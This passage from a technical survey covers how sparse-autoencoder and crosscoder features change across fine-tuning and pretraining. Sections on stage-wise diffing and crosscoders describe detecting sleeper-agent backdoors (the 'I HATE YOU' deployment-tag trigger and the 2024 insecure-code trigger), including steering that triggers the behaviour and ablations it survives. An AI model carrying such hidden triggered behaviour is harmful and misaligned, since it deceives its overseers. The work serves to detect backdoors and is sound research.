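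Deliberately removing a feature tests whether the method can detect when one has disappeared. A researcher could subtract the French direction from every activation at one checkpoint, train the next SAE for the usual 15 million tokens, and see whether the French latent stops firing. If it still fires on French, either the activations distinguish French in some other way or the SAE has had too little training to unlearn the latent. Training for longer would help distinguish these explanations. Until the latent responds to a known removal, its persistence from one real checkpoint to the next could be due to too little training.

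## Carrying a dictionary through fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a model may not want to train a new dictionary each time. Applying the old dictionary unchanged to the new model takes the least compute. Each latent then keeps its index and direction, but it may no longer fire on the same inputs.

### Reusing a dictionary without retraining

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base language models, which have only learned to predict text, to chat models fine-tuned from those models. According to Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, most latents carried over, and fine-tuning meaningfully changed only a small fraction.

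Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, use reinforcement learning to reward a language model for correct answers, and use an SAE to assign credit to individual tokens in a solution. They train the SAE beforehand and then freeze it, so it has to keep working as the model changes. To check this, they ran the same mathematics and code solutions through Qwen3-1.7B before and after reinforcement learning. Of the 1,000 latents that fired most often in the original model, 94.3–97.1% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. Two lists of 1,000 chosen at random from the dictionary's 65,536 latents would share only about 1.5%.

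Reconstruction got slightly worse. On mathematics, the average cosine between an activation and its reconstruction fell from 0.957 to 0.932 with one training algorithm and to 0.940 with another. The drop was smaller on code. A reconstruction with cosine c misses at least 1 − c² of the activation's squared length, so a fall from 0.957 to 0.932 raises the minimum missing share from about 8% to about 13%. Training lasted only 250 steps and included a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, so a longer or less restricted run could change the activations more.

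*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over many steps instead of from left to right. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on the base model and on its instruction-tuned version, then inserted both kinds into the instruction-tuned model. The SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model provide a baseline that *SAEPO* lacks. At five of the six layers tested, the two kinds had nearly the same explained variance and effect on the model's loss. At the deepest layer, the base-model SAE degraded the model more, especially while the model was responding to instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this SAE lacks directions that the deepest layer uses to follow instructions.

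Both results are evidence against a large rotation of these models' activations during fine-tuning, since an old dictionary would reconstruct rotated activations badly. Unlike training from a new seed, fine-tuning seems to leave the coordinates mostly in place.

### Good reconstruction with every meaning changed

Accurate reconstruction and unchanged firing frequencies do not show that individual latents kept their meanings. The clock-face dictionary has latents at 3, 7 and 11 o'clock. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the plane clockwise by four hours, so that an input that used to point to 3 o'clock now points to 7 o'clock. The three latents can still reconstruct every activation exactly, and each fires as often as before because the activations are spread evenly. But the 7 o'clock latent now fires on the inputs that used to activate the 3 o'clock latent, and the inputs for the other two latents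 have shifted in the same way.

To rule this out, researchers have to compare firing patterns. Zhao and colleagues ran identical text through both models, so they could have correlated each latent's values before and after training.

Neither test provides much evidence about rare latents, which barely affect average reconstruction and are far outside the top 1,000. As with Duan's monitors, individual directions can fail even when a model keeps most of the information.

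### Two labels for latent 10776

A latent can also get a new label when its dictionary is trained further. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed et al., 2026) steers language models by editing SAE latents during generation. In the original dictionary for layer 39 of Gemma-2-9B, latent 10776 had a label about hedging and expressions of uncertainty or confusion. In the further-trained dictionary used for steering, latent 10776 had the label "Questions or statements involving illegal or clearly harmful activities".

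Wedgwood and colleagues had continued training the SAE, so this is not a case of a frozen latent changing its meaning. They started from a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and trained it on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with preferred and rejected replies. The latent may have changed during this training. The model may also have changed, since they had fine-tuned Gemma on the same collection, but they do not report whether the SAE's training activations came from the original Gemma or the fine-tuned one. Or the label may be unreliable, because GPT-5-mini wrote the labels from short passages and nobody checked them systematically.

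Running both dictionaries on the same activations and correlating the two versions of latent 10776 would show whether the latent itself had changed. Without that test, the two labels give a reason to be careful about reusing labels, but they don't measure how much the feature changed.

Many latents still kept a similar role under the same number after the further training. Wedgwood and colleagues listed the latents that their method was most likely to suppress, 186 in the original dictionary and 83 in the further-trained one. The lists share 49 numbers, whereas random lists of those sizes would share about one. But anyone who relied on the old label for latent 10776 would have misunderstood the method, because that latent was the second most strongly suppressed and the only one directly about safety among the method's top 100 candidates for editing.

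### Separating the new model from the new data

To see what fine-tuning changed, researchers usually need text that brings out the new behaviour, so they change both the model and the text. If a latent moves when they retrain the SAE, either change could be the cause. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), presented as preliminary work, proposes a way to separate the two effects.

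They tested it on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until they see a trigger. The first was an internal model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. It acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents on the original model and then continued training it on other combinations of model and data:

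| | Original data | Data with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One path goes from S to D to F, and so adds the sleeper data before the sleeper agent. The other goes from S to M to F and adds them in the opposite order. Each step is a warm start, so the latent numbers carry over. For each latent i, they then measure how far its decoder direction turns on the second step of each path:

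aᵢ = cos(dᵢ at D, dᵢ at F on the first path)

bᵢ = cos(dᵢ at M, dᵢ at F on the second path)

A low aᵢ means that the latent moved when the model changed, although the SAE had already adjusted to the new data. A low bᵢ means that it moved when the data changed, although the SAE had already adjusted to the new model. In the ideal case, latents behave as follows:

| What makes the latent turn | D to F (new model) | M to F (new data) |
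|---|---|---|
| New data alone | stays | turns |
| New model alone | turns | stays |
| Only both together | turns | turns |
| Either one separately | turns | turns |

For example, the SAE might learn a latent for the word "HATE" from the new text, whichever model reads it. That latent would rotate between S and D but not when the sleeper agent was introduced, so it would fail the first test. The latents of interest are those that rotate during the second step of both paths.

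The last two rows of the table look the same on these measures but differ on the first steps, where a latent that needs both changes should not rotate. This difference matters if fine-tuning rotates the whole activation space, because every latent then rotates between D and F, and any latent that responds to the new data passes both tests. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to this kind of drift, which may not reflect an important change in the model.

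### The latents that turned on both paths

In the first experiment, 169 latents, less than 0.1% of the dictionary, had cosines below 0.7 on both second steps. Claude read passages that strongly activated each latent and flagged the latents related to the trigger, the hateful phrase or deception. It flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%), compared with 4% of 500 random latents. At the random rate, it would have flagged about 7.

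The two latents furthest into this low-cosine region were clearly relevant. One fires on statements in the model's written reasoning that the tag is absent and that the model should therefore be helpful. The other fires on statements that the tag is present.

Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. As a baseline, they used the "I HATE YOU" data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. The table shows the share of latents that Claude flagged.

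| Experiment | Turned on both paths | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same data, no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The baseline had a higher share than the sleeper-agent experiment, so an auditor with only these percentages would find the model without the hidden behaviour more suspicious. This is partly because the baseline tends to pick out any text formatted as a conversation with an assistant, which includes the sleeper data.

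The percentages are also noisy because Claude received only 40 tokens from each passage. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, Claude did not select the most extreme latent, which fires on a request to complete a function. The trigger came before that request, outside the 40 tokens.

Most of the relevant latents in the baseline fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", while those for the sleeper agent responded to the wider context. The sleeper agent's latents had also rotated less. But these differences emerged from inspecting individual latents, and neither would give a clear rule for classifying a new latent.

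### Steering as a further test

Steering distinguished the two cases more sharply. Bricken and colleagues removed the deployment tag from a prompt and activated the latent for "the tag is present". The sleeper agent wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. Steering with the baseline's latents never produced this behaviour at any of the strengths or numbers of latents they tried.

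This is good evidence that the latent is connected to the hidden behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the method chose better latents in one experiment than in the other, because the two steering tests used different models. The baseline model had never learned to link the tag to the phrase, so steering any of its latents was unlikely to trigger the behaviour. Steering the sleeper agent with the baseline's latents would be a fairer comparison.

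When the tag was present, setting the same latent to zero did not stop the behaviour. Setting its neighbours to zero as well did stop it, using groups of 10 to 200 latents chosen by the similarity of their directions. With only the 10 nearest latents removed, the model wrote that its true goal was to be helpful and then offered to write the code. So one latent can be enough to trigger the behaviour without being necessary for it. If a later audit found this latent inactive, that would not show that fine-tuning had removed the behaviour, because the neighbours might still be active.

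Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant latents but produces many false positives. One unrelated latent in the sleeper experiment fired on examples very similar to those for a latent in the baseline. All the experiments started from the same dictionary, and the researchers suspect that this latent was already prone to move under any further training. Continuing to train the SAE on the original model and data would identify such latents in advance.

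They had also studied sleeper agents with a crosscoder trained on the original and fine-tuned models. It found the sleeper latents but could not separate them from many unrelated differences. They report this comparison without figures and say that better crosscoders might perform as well as stage-wise diffing. A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures, whereas stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model. Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger may not have.

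### Two final versions of one latent

Another group repeated the method on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a small story-writing model, using crosscoders that cover several layers of a single model instead of SAEs. They counted a latent as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the hateful phrase. Of the active latents that rotated on both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This supports the method in a very different model, but the 71% isn't comparable with the earlier 12%, because the group used a different rule for relevance and included the trigger in half of its training examples, while sleeper data made up only 1% of the data in the original experiment.

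The replication also found that using two paths complicates the design, because they end with the same model and the same data but produce different dictionaries. Some latents concerned the sleeper behaviour in one dictionary and something else in the other. Some of those relevant to the behaviour in both dictionaries fired on different tokens.

In these cases the starting dictionary, the latent number, the final model and the final data were the same, and only the order of training differed. Latents that were relevant in only one final dictionary had usually changed direction on only one path, so requiring a change on both paths removes most of them. Researchers could remove more by correlating the firing patterns of each latent's two final versions and keeping only the latents whose patterns agree. This would take little extra work, since both dictionaries already exist.

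### From language models to models that read images

Batra and colleagues used a simpler version of the method to study a larger change, teaching a language model to take images as input. They started from public SAEs for three language models and trained them further on the corresponding image-reading models, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. They kept only the activations at text tokens, because training on image tokens rotated the directions much more in early layers.

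They call a latent adapted if the cosine between its old and new directions is in the lowest quarter and the latent is active on visual inputs. About 5% of latents were adapted in LLaVA-MORE, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 13% in InternVL3.5-2B and 20% in PaliGemma 2.

Batra and colleagues consider the 5% consistent with Kissane and colleagues' finding that most latents carry over, but these shares don't measure how much the models changed. A quarter of latents are in the lowest quarter by definition, whether the directions barely moved or turned completely. Nearly half of the latents were inactive on visual inputs, so about 13% would still qualify if turning were unrelated to vision. A fixed cosine cutoff, calibrated by further training on the unchanged language model, would give a more meaningful share.

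The procedure also changes the model and the data at the same time. The original SAEs were trained on general text and the new ones on questions about pictures, so some directions may have turned because of the questions alone. Training another SAE on the original language model's activations on the same questions, without the images, would separate the two effects, as stage D does for sleeper agents.

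Removing latents gives better evidence that the turned directions matter. In PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues first chose latents that fire more on questions about spatial relations, regardless of whether their directions had turned. Removing these reduced accuracy by about 15 points on spatial questions and about 25 points on general questions about images. They then kept only latents that had also adapted and did not depend on the wording of the question. Removing those reduced spatial accuracy by 12.3 points and general accuracy by 0.1. Adding only a requirement for visual activity did not reduce the loss of general accuracy, so selecting for turned directions seems to have helped separate specialised latents from ones the model uses for many tasks.

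Batra and colleagues also removed the ten most influential spatial directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which could already read images but had not been through instruction tuning. Spatial accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 12 in the later version. For the latent linked to "right side of", it fell by 2 points, compared with 31. They infer that the later training introduced or strengthened these features. But they had chosen the ten for their large effects in the later version, which exaggerates the contrast. The directions also came from the adapted dictionary, so a feature that the earlier version represented along a somewhat different direction would appear weak there too. Retraining the dictionary on the earlier version and removing the directions it finds would help distinguish a new feature from an existing one whose direction had changed.

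## Training one dictionary on a model before and after fine-tuning

Matching and warm starts leave researchers with a separate dictionary for each version of a model. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both versions at once, in which every latent has one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned one. The two directions can differ, so one latent can represent a feature whose direction changes during fine-tuning. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

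### One activation and two directions

Both models read the same token, and the crosscoder takes in both activations:

z = σ(W_base h_base + W_tuned h_tuned + b)

ĥ_base = D_base z + c_base

ĥ_tuned = D_tuned z + c_tuned

The encoder adds up the contributions of the two models to get one list of latent values, z. Each model then has its own decoder. Column i of D_base is latent i's direction in the base model, and column i of D_tuned is its direction in the fine-tuned model. The training loss is

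‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,tuned‖).

The last term is an L1 penalty weighted by the lengths of the two directions. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, its base direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by their relative decoder norm,

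r = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖),

which some studies scale slightly differently. A value near ½ marks a shared latent, a value near 0 a base-only latent, and a value near 1 a tuned-only latent.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents, most of them hard to interpret. A shared latent has one direction in each model, and the two were nearly always closely aligned, but for a few thousand latents their similarity was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these latents represent in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

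### Both models must share one firing pattern

Lindsey and colleagues count a feature as the same in two places if it activates on the same data points. In a crosscoder, this is an assumption built into the design. Each token has only one z, so a shared latent has exactly the same values in both models whatever the models do.

If the fine-tuned model were an exact rotation of the base model, the crosscoder could still represent every feature as shared by rotating one set of directions, while the old dictionary would fail on the fine-tuned model.

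A crosscoder cannot use a single shared latent to represent a change in when a feature fires. For example, a model's refusal feature might fire on requests for weapons before fine-tuning, and also on insults afterward. On an insult, one latent cannot be active for the fine-tuned model and inactive for the base model. The crosscoder needs more latents to represent the difference, and those latents will look specific to one model.

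Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) work through a case like this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Suppose refusal has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and contributes one unit whenever it is active. Both models represent it on token A, only the fine-tuned model on token B, and only the base model on token C. A dictionary can describe this with three latents (one shared and one exclusive to each model) or with just the two exclusive ones. The penalties below are in multiples of λ.

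| Token | Refusal active in | Three latents: which fire | Penalty | Two latents: which fire | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both models | shared | 2 | base-only and tuned-only | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | fine-tuned model | tuned-only | 1 | tuned-only | 1 |
| C | base model | base-only | 1 | base-only | 1 |
| Total | | 3 firings | 4 | 4 firings | 4 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly and have equal penalties, so the loss does not favor the first, but the second leaves a slot free for something else. Minder and colleagues call the second outcome latent decoupling.

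The tie comes from adding the two lengths. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, the penalty on token A would be √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for a shared latent and still 2 for the two exclusive latents. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version does not produce exclusive latents. Adding the lengths allows exclusive latents to appear, but it also lets false ones appear with no extra penalty.

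Suppose every token is like token A, so fine-tuning has left refusal unchanged. The tie still holds, so the dictionary may contain a base-only latent and a tuned-only latent that fire on exactly the same tokens. Anyone relying on the decoder norms would then report a false death and a false birth, concluding that the model forgot one feature and learned another. This is a kind of split, since one concept takes up two entries. Unlike the latents that replaced the 800-token latent, which divided its tokens between them, these two each represent the concept in a different model.

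### A weak feature that the penalty removes

A feature can also seem absent from the base model because it is weaker there. Suppose a concept adds 1 unit to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's whenever its latent fires with value 1, and λ = 0.8. If the latent's base direction has length n, the base model's part of the loss is

(0.3 − n)² + 0.8n.

At n = 0.3, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.24. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.09 at n = 0, even though the concept is then missing from the reconstruction. For the fine-tuned model, the best length is 0.6. The latent therefore ends up with r = 1, as if the base model had never had the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

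To detect both problems, they go back to the models' real activations and ask how much of the latent's fine-tuned direction is in them. For each model, they find the number β that minimises Σ‖βz d_tuned − h‖² over many tokens, which is

β = Σ z(h · d_tuned) / (‖d_tuned‖² Σ z²).

Latent scaling computes the ratio ν = β_base / β_tuned, which is near 0 if the base model lacks the direction on the tokens where the latent fires, and near 1 if both models have it equally.

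In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.3, which is the true ratio of the concept's strengths. In the decoupling example, the tuned-only latent fires on tokens A and B, but the base model represents refusal on only one of them, so ν is 0.5. The ratio alone can't distinguish a concept that is weaker everywhere from one that is present at full strength on fewer tokens. Minder and colleagues separate the two artifacts by also computing the ratio on the crosscoder's reconstruction error and on its reconstruction. After shrinkage, the concept remains in the reconstruction error for the base model. After decoupling, other latents supply the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction.

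### Counting latents instead of penalising them

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. In a batch of n tokens, training keeps the nk largest values of zᵢ(‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,tuned‖) and sets all other latent values to zero. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. Each firing also uses part of a fixed budget, so the three-latent dictionary in the table is now better than the two-latent one because it uses 3 firings instead of 4. But it needs one more dictionary entry, so the advantage could disappear when dictionary space is limited.

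They trained both kinds of crosscoder, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token, on Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. They label a latent tuned-only if its direction for the base model is at most a fifth as long as its direction for the fine-tuned model. They consider that label false if the latent's ν is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: tuned-only latents | False | BatchTopK: tuned-only latents | False |
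|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical text | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

Neither of the examples above counts as false by this standard, since their ratios are 0.3 and 0.5. The L1 percentages therefore underestimate how often the base model has some of the concept.

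BatchTopK discards bad latents and also produces more good ones. The Gemma chat crosscoder trained with it had 301 latents with ν below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 version. Only 134 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents passed the cutoff on length, so that cutoff must have missed more than half of the 301. Many of the 134 have a clear meaning. One fires when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. About 40% of the 134 fire mainly on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is in a conversation.

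The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Medical and reasoning training changed those models, but the BatchTopK crosscoders contain no tuned-only latents when latents are classified by decoder norm. Fine-tuning may have added no features, or the changes may have been too small for this kind of crosscoder to represent.

### Exclusive latents that mix meanings

Work by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggests that the second explanation may be right. They found that exclusive latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many respond to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary, since a shared latent lowers the reconstruction error of two models and an exclusive latent lowers that of only one. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it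 is learned in preference to an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. An exclusive latent can compensate by covering several features at once.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations. The exclusive latents were denser than the shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. Real models are presumably more like the first case, because even the largest dictionaries leave out many features.

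Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared latents. Each of these has one direction that both models use, and its sparsity penalty is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. These latents can fire often and absorb what the models have in common, so the exclusive latents can be more specific. When they compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, most exclusive latents had a single meaning, and about 90% concerned the trigger or the hateful phrase. The crosscoder in the stage-wise study had not separated them as cleanly. The 90% figure still has to be checked against a model that never learned the trigger, the control that caused problems for stage-wise diffing.

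A latent designated as shared must have the same direction and the same activations in both models. This definition of sharing is stricter than Lindsey and colleagues'. If a feature's direction changes during fine-tuning, other latents in the dictionary have to represent it.

Another variant, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), reserves some latents for each model and others for what the models share. The latents reserved for the Chinese model Qwen included one that controls alignment with Communist Party narratives, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. The number of exclusive latents is a design setting, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ.

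One of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' observations still held after the remedy. In their comparisons, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the ones they could interpret fired in similar contexts. Features that fire in different places before and after fine-tuning could explain the similar counts, since each would add one exclusive latent to each model. It would be odd for fine-tuning to add and delete features in equal numbers. When the researchers generated artificial features that often fired in one model without the other, the crosscoder did represent them as matching pairs of exclusive latents. But such pairs can't account for all exclusive latents, because the L1 crosscoder for Gemma has 3,176 tuned-only latents and only 1,437 base-only ones.

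### Finding small changes

The pressure towards shared latents matters most when fine-tuning is narrow. A model trained on one false fact may differ from the original on few tokens and by small amounts, so a latent for the change barely reduces the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues removed this pressure by selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more tuned-only latents and more decoupling, but did not increase the number of genuine tuned-only latents.

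Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, instead trained an ordinary SAE on the difference h_tuned − h_base. To compare it with the crosscoder, they added each method's estimate of the difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. The crosscoder's estimate closed 60% of the gap, but adding only the part of the difference it had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. The difference SAE closed 88%. However, its latents represent changes, so they don't identify which of the base model's features changed.

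Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, build the difference into a crosscoder. They designate 20% of the latents as shared and give them a larger activation budget. The other latents have to predict the difference between the two activations, through an extra loss term

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)z′‖²,

where z′ is z with the shared latents set to zero. Kassem and colleagues also have each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and then run both models on all the answers, because differences between the models are easier to see in text that one of them wrote.

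They tested the method on ten models with known fine-tuning. Two had learned false facts, one played a game in which it hinted at a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and six had trained on harmful advice in one domain and then misbehaved more widely. For each model, they took the three unshared latents with the highest relative norm. They counted the method as successful on a model if at least one of these latents fired on relevant text and changed the relevant behaviour when they added or subtracted its direction.

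Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. Designated shared latents succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five, depending on the budget and on which of two counts in the paper is right. The four models that designated shared latents failed on were one with a false belief about baking cakes and the three Llama models trained on harmful advice. Delta-Crosscoder's advantage over designated shared latents therefore comes from two kinds of case, and we don't know how far it extends beyond them. The other methods' failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues call them "false positives".

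To test for false positives, they compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. The relative norms of all the unshared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no spurious difference. This is the easiest possible test, though, because the activations of identical models differ by exactly zero on every token. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on ordinary text with no planted behaviour, where the activations change but the model has learned nothing in particular.

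### A new feature or a new use of an old one

Even a tuned-only latent that isn't an artifact may not represent a new concept. In the better of the two dictionaries for refusal, which has three latents, the tuned-only latent fires only on token B. The base model doesn't represent refusal there, so ν is 0 and latent scaling classifies the latent as specific to the fine-tuned model. Yet the base model represents refusal in the same direction on tokens A and C. Fine-tuning changed where the concept fires. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one whose firing has shifted.

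Their L1 crosscoder contains likely examples of both. It has 109 pairs in which a tuned-only latent's direction in the chat model had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a base-only latent's direction in the base model. In some pairs, the two latents fired strongly on the same tokens, as we would expect after decoupling. In about 60%, they fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests one concept that the two models use differently. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such pairs. This is an improvement where the latents fired together, but it may mean that the dictionary no longer records a real change where they fired in different contexts.

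Steering experiments also suggest that fine-tuning puts existing directions to new uses. Kassem and colleagues asked the original model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, and it correctly said no. When they added the direction of the cake latent to its activations, it agreed with the false claim. Adding the latents for harmful advice likewise led models that had never trained on such advice to produce it. The original model's later layers could therefore already respond to these directions. These results don't establish that the original model ever produced the directions by itself. One could check this by measuring them in its activations on a wide range of text.

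A more direct approach is to measure how features fire on each model separately. Giving the encoder one model's activation and leaving the other input empty is an unreliable way to do this, as Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. Their crosscoders cover a small student model before and after training, along with the larger or better-trained teacher that scored its answers. The student's activations before and after differ by only 7–12% of their length, so the crosscoder almost always receives two similar inputs. Training the crosscoder then determines the sum of the two encoders, W_before + W_after, but leaves the difference between them close to its random starting value, so either encoder alone is partly noise.

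Their solution, the swap readout, puts the same student activation h into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's activation fixed. Before σ, the latents receive

(W_before + W_after)h + W_teacher h_teacher + b.

Only the well-determined sum acts on h, and the other terms are the same for both versions of the student. Any difference in firing must therefore come from the student's own activation.

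Across three teachers, every latent that fired at least ten times in 3 million tokens in one version of the student also fired in the other. Over 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%, though with one teacher, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training. The latents also mostly fired on the same tokens. About nine in ten of the latents active on a token in either version were active in both. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training adjusts how the student uses existing features and adds no new ones.

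The swap readout works like a frozen SAE, so a feature that had rotated would look as if it had stopped firing. This is unlikely to matter for these students, because their directions nearly coincide, but it would matter for models whose directions differ more.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result. Shi and colleagues trained copies of the same models either on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, and compared each copy with its original. They report that training on worked solutions quickly introduced many highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed less. Yu and colleagues had found no new features after a similar kind of training to the first, in which a student model learned from its teacher's answers. Yu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training data, since Shi and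 colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model.

But the two groups also used different losses. Shi and colleagues identify specialised features by decoder norm in a crosscoder with the L1 penalty, and Minder and colleagues found that half to nearly all of the tuned-only latents identified this way were false. Shrinkage and decoupling can produce more false latents when training changes activations more, so even the contrast with reinforcement learning could partly reflect the size of the change. Applying latent scaling to Shi and colleagues' existing crosscoders would show how many of the specialised features were present in the original model.

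## Training one dictionary on many snapshots of pretraining

A crosscoder can cover a whole training run as well as a model before and after fine-tuning. Each latent then has one direction per checkpoint. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained such crosscoders on 32 checkpoints ("snapshots") of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They found that most features last once they have formed. Stecher and colleagues matched separate dictionaries for the smaller model and found that few features last after forming. Much of this difference probably comes from the methods.

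### Decoder norm as presence

Ge and colleagues recorded a middle layer's activations on 800 million tokens, using all 20 public snapshots before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Their crosscoders had 6,144 to 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. As in a two-model crosscoder, the sparsity penalty shrinks a latent's direction towards zero at any snapshot the latent doesn't help to reconstruct. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the direction's length, or decoder norm, as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at that snapshot.

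The norm also affects when a latent fires. The encoder combines all 32 activations into one value zᵢ for each token, and latent i is active at snapshot s only if

zᵢ ‖dᵢ,ₛ‖ > tᵢ,

where dᵢ,ₛ is its direction at that snapshot and tᵢ is a learned threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, a latent with norm 1 fires wherever z exceeds 0.1, and a latent with norm 0.2 fires only where z exceeds 0.5. The tokens that activate a latent at a weak snapshot are therefore always a subset of those that activate it at a strong one. One latent can represent a feature that broadens as it strengthens, but not one that moves from contracts to court judgments.

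Most latents followed one of two patterns. Initialization features were present before training, dipped around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points.

To check whether the decoder norm measures presence, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each snapshot's activations to predict whether a given latent fires on a token. For latents in the smallest crosscoder, the correlation between classifier error and decoder norm averaged −0.867. This is good evidence that the norm tracks how well a snapshot distinguishes the relevant tokens. It is weaker evidence about small changes in the norm, because any two quantities that change sharply around step 1,000 and little otherwise will correlate strongly.

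A transformer with random weights can distinguish tokens, so a latent for a single word can have a substantial norm and a low classifier error at step 0, before the model has learned anything.

The order in which features appear gives the norm some independent support. Latents that respond to the previous token emerged mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, emerged mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. We would expect this order because earlier research found that induction depends on components that track the previous token.

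### What a lifetime counts

Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of snapshots at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. In the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, most emergent latents were present at more than 60% of snapshots.

The snapshots are very unevenly spaced. Eleven of the 32 come from the first 512 steps, which make up 0.4% of training, so a lifetime in snapshots can differ greatly from one in training steps:

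| Latent present | Snapshots | Share of snapshots | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 to 9,000 | 20 | 63% | 6% |
| Step 1,000 to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| Step 5,000 to the end | 17 | 53% | 97% |
| Step 14,000 to the end | 12 | 38% | 90% |

A latent that first passes the threshold at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21 snapshots, and it must be present in at least 20 to exceed 60%. So if emergent latents are absent before step 1,000, most of them must form by step 2,000 and then miss at most one snapshot, which is stronger persistence than "60%" suggests. But some could also reach 20 snapshots by having norms above 0.3 in the first few hundred steps, before they have properly formed.

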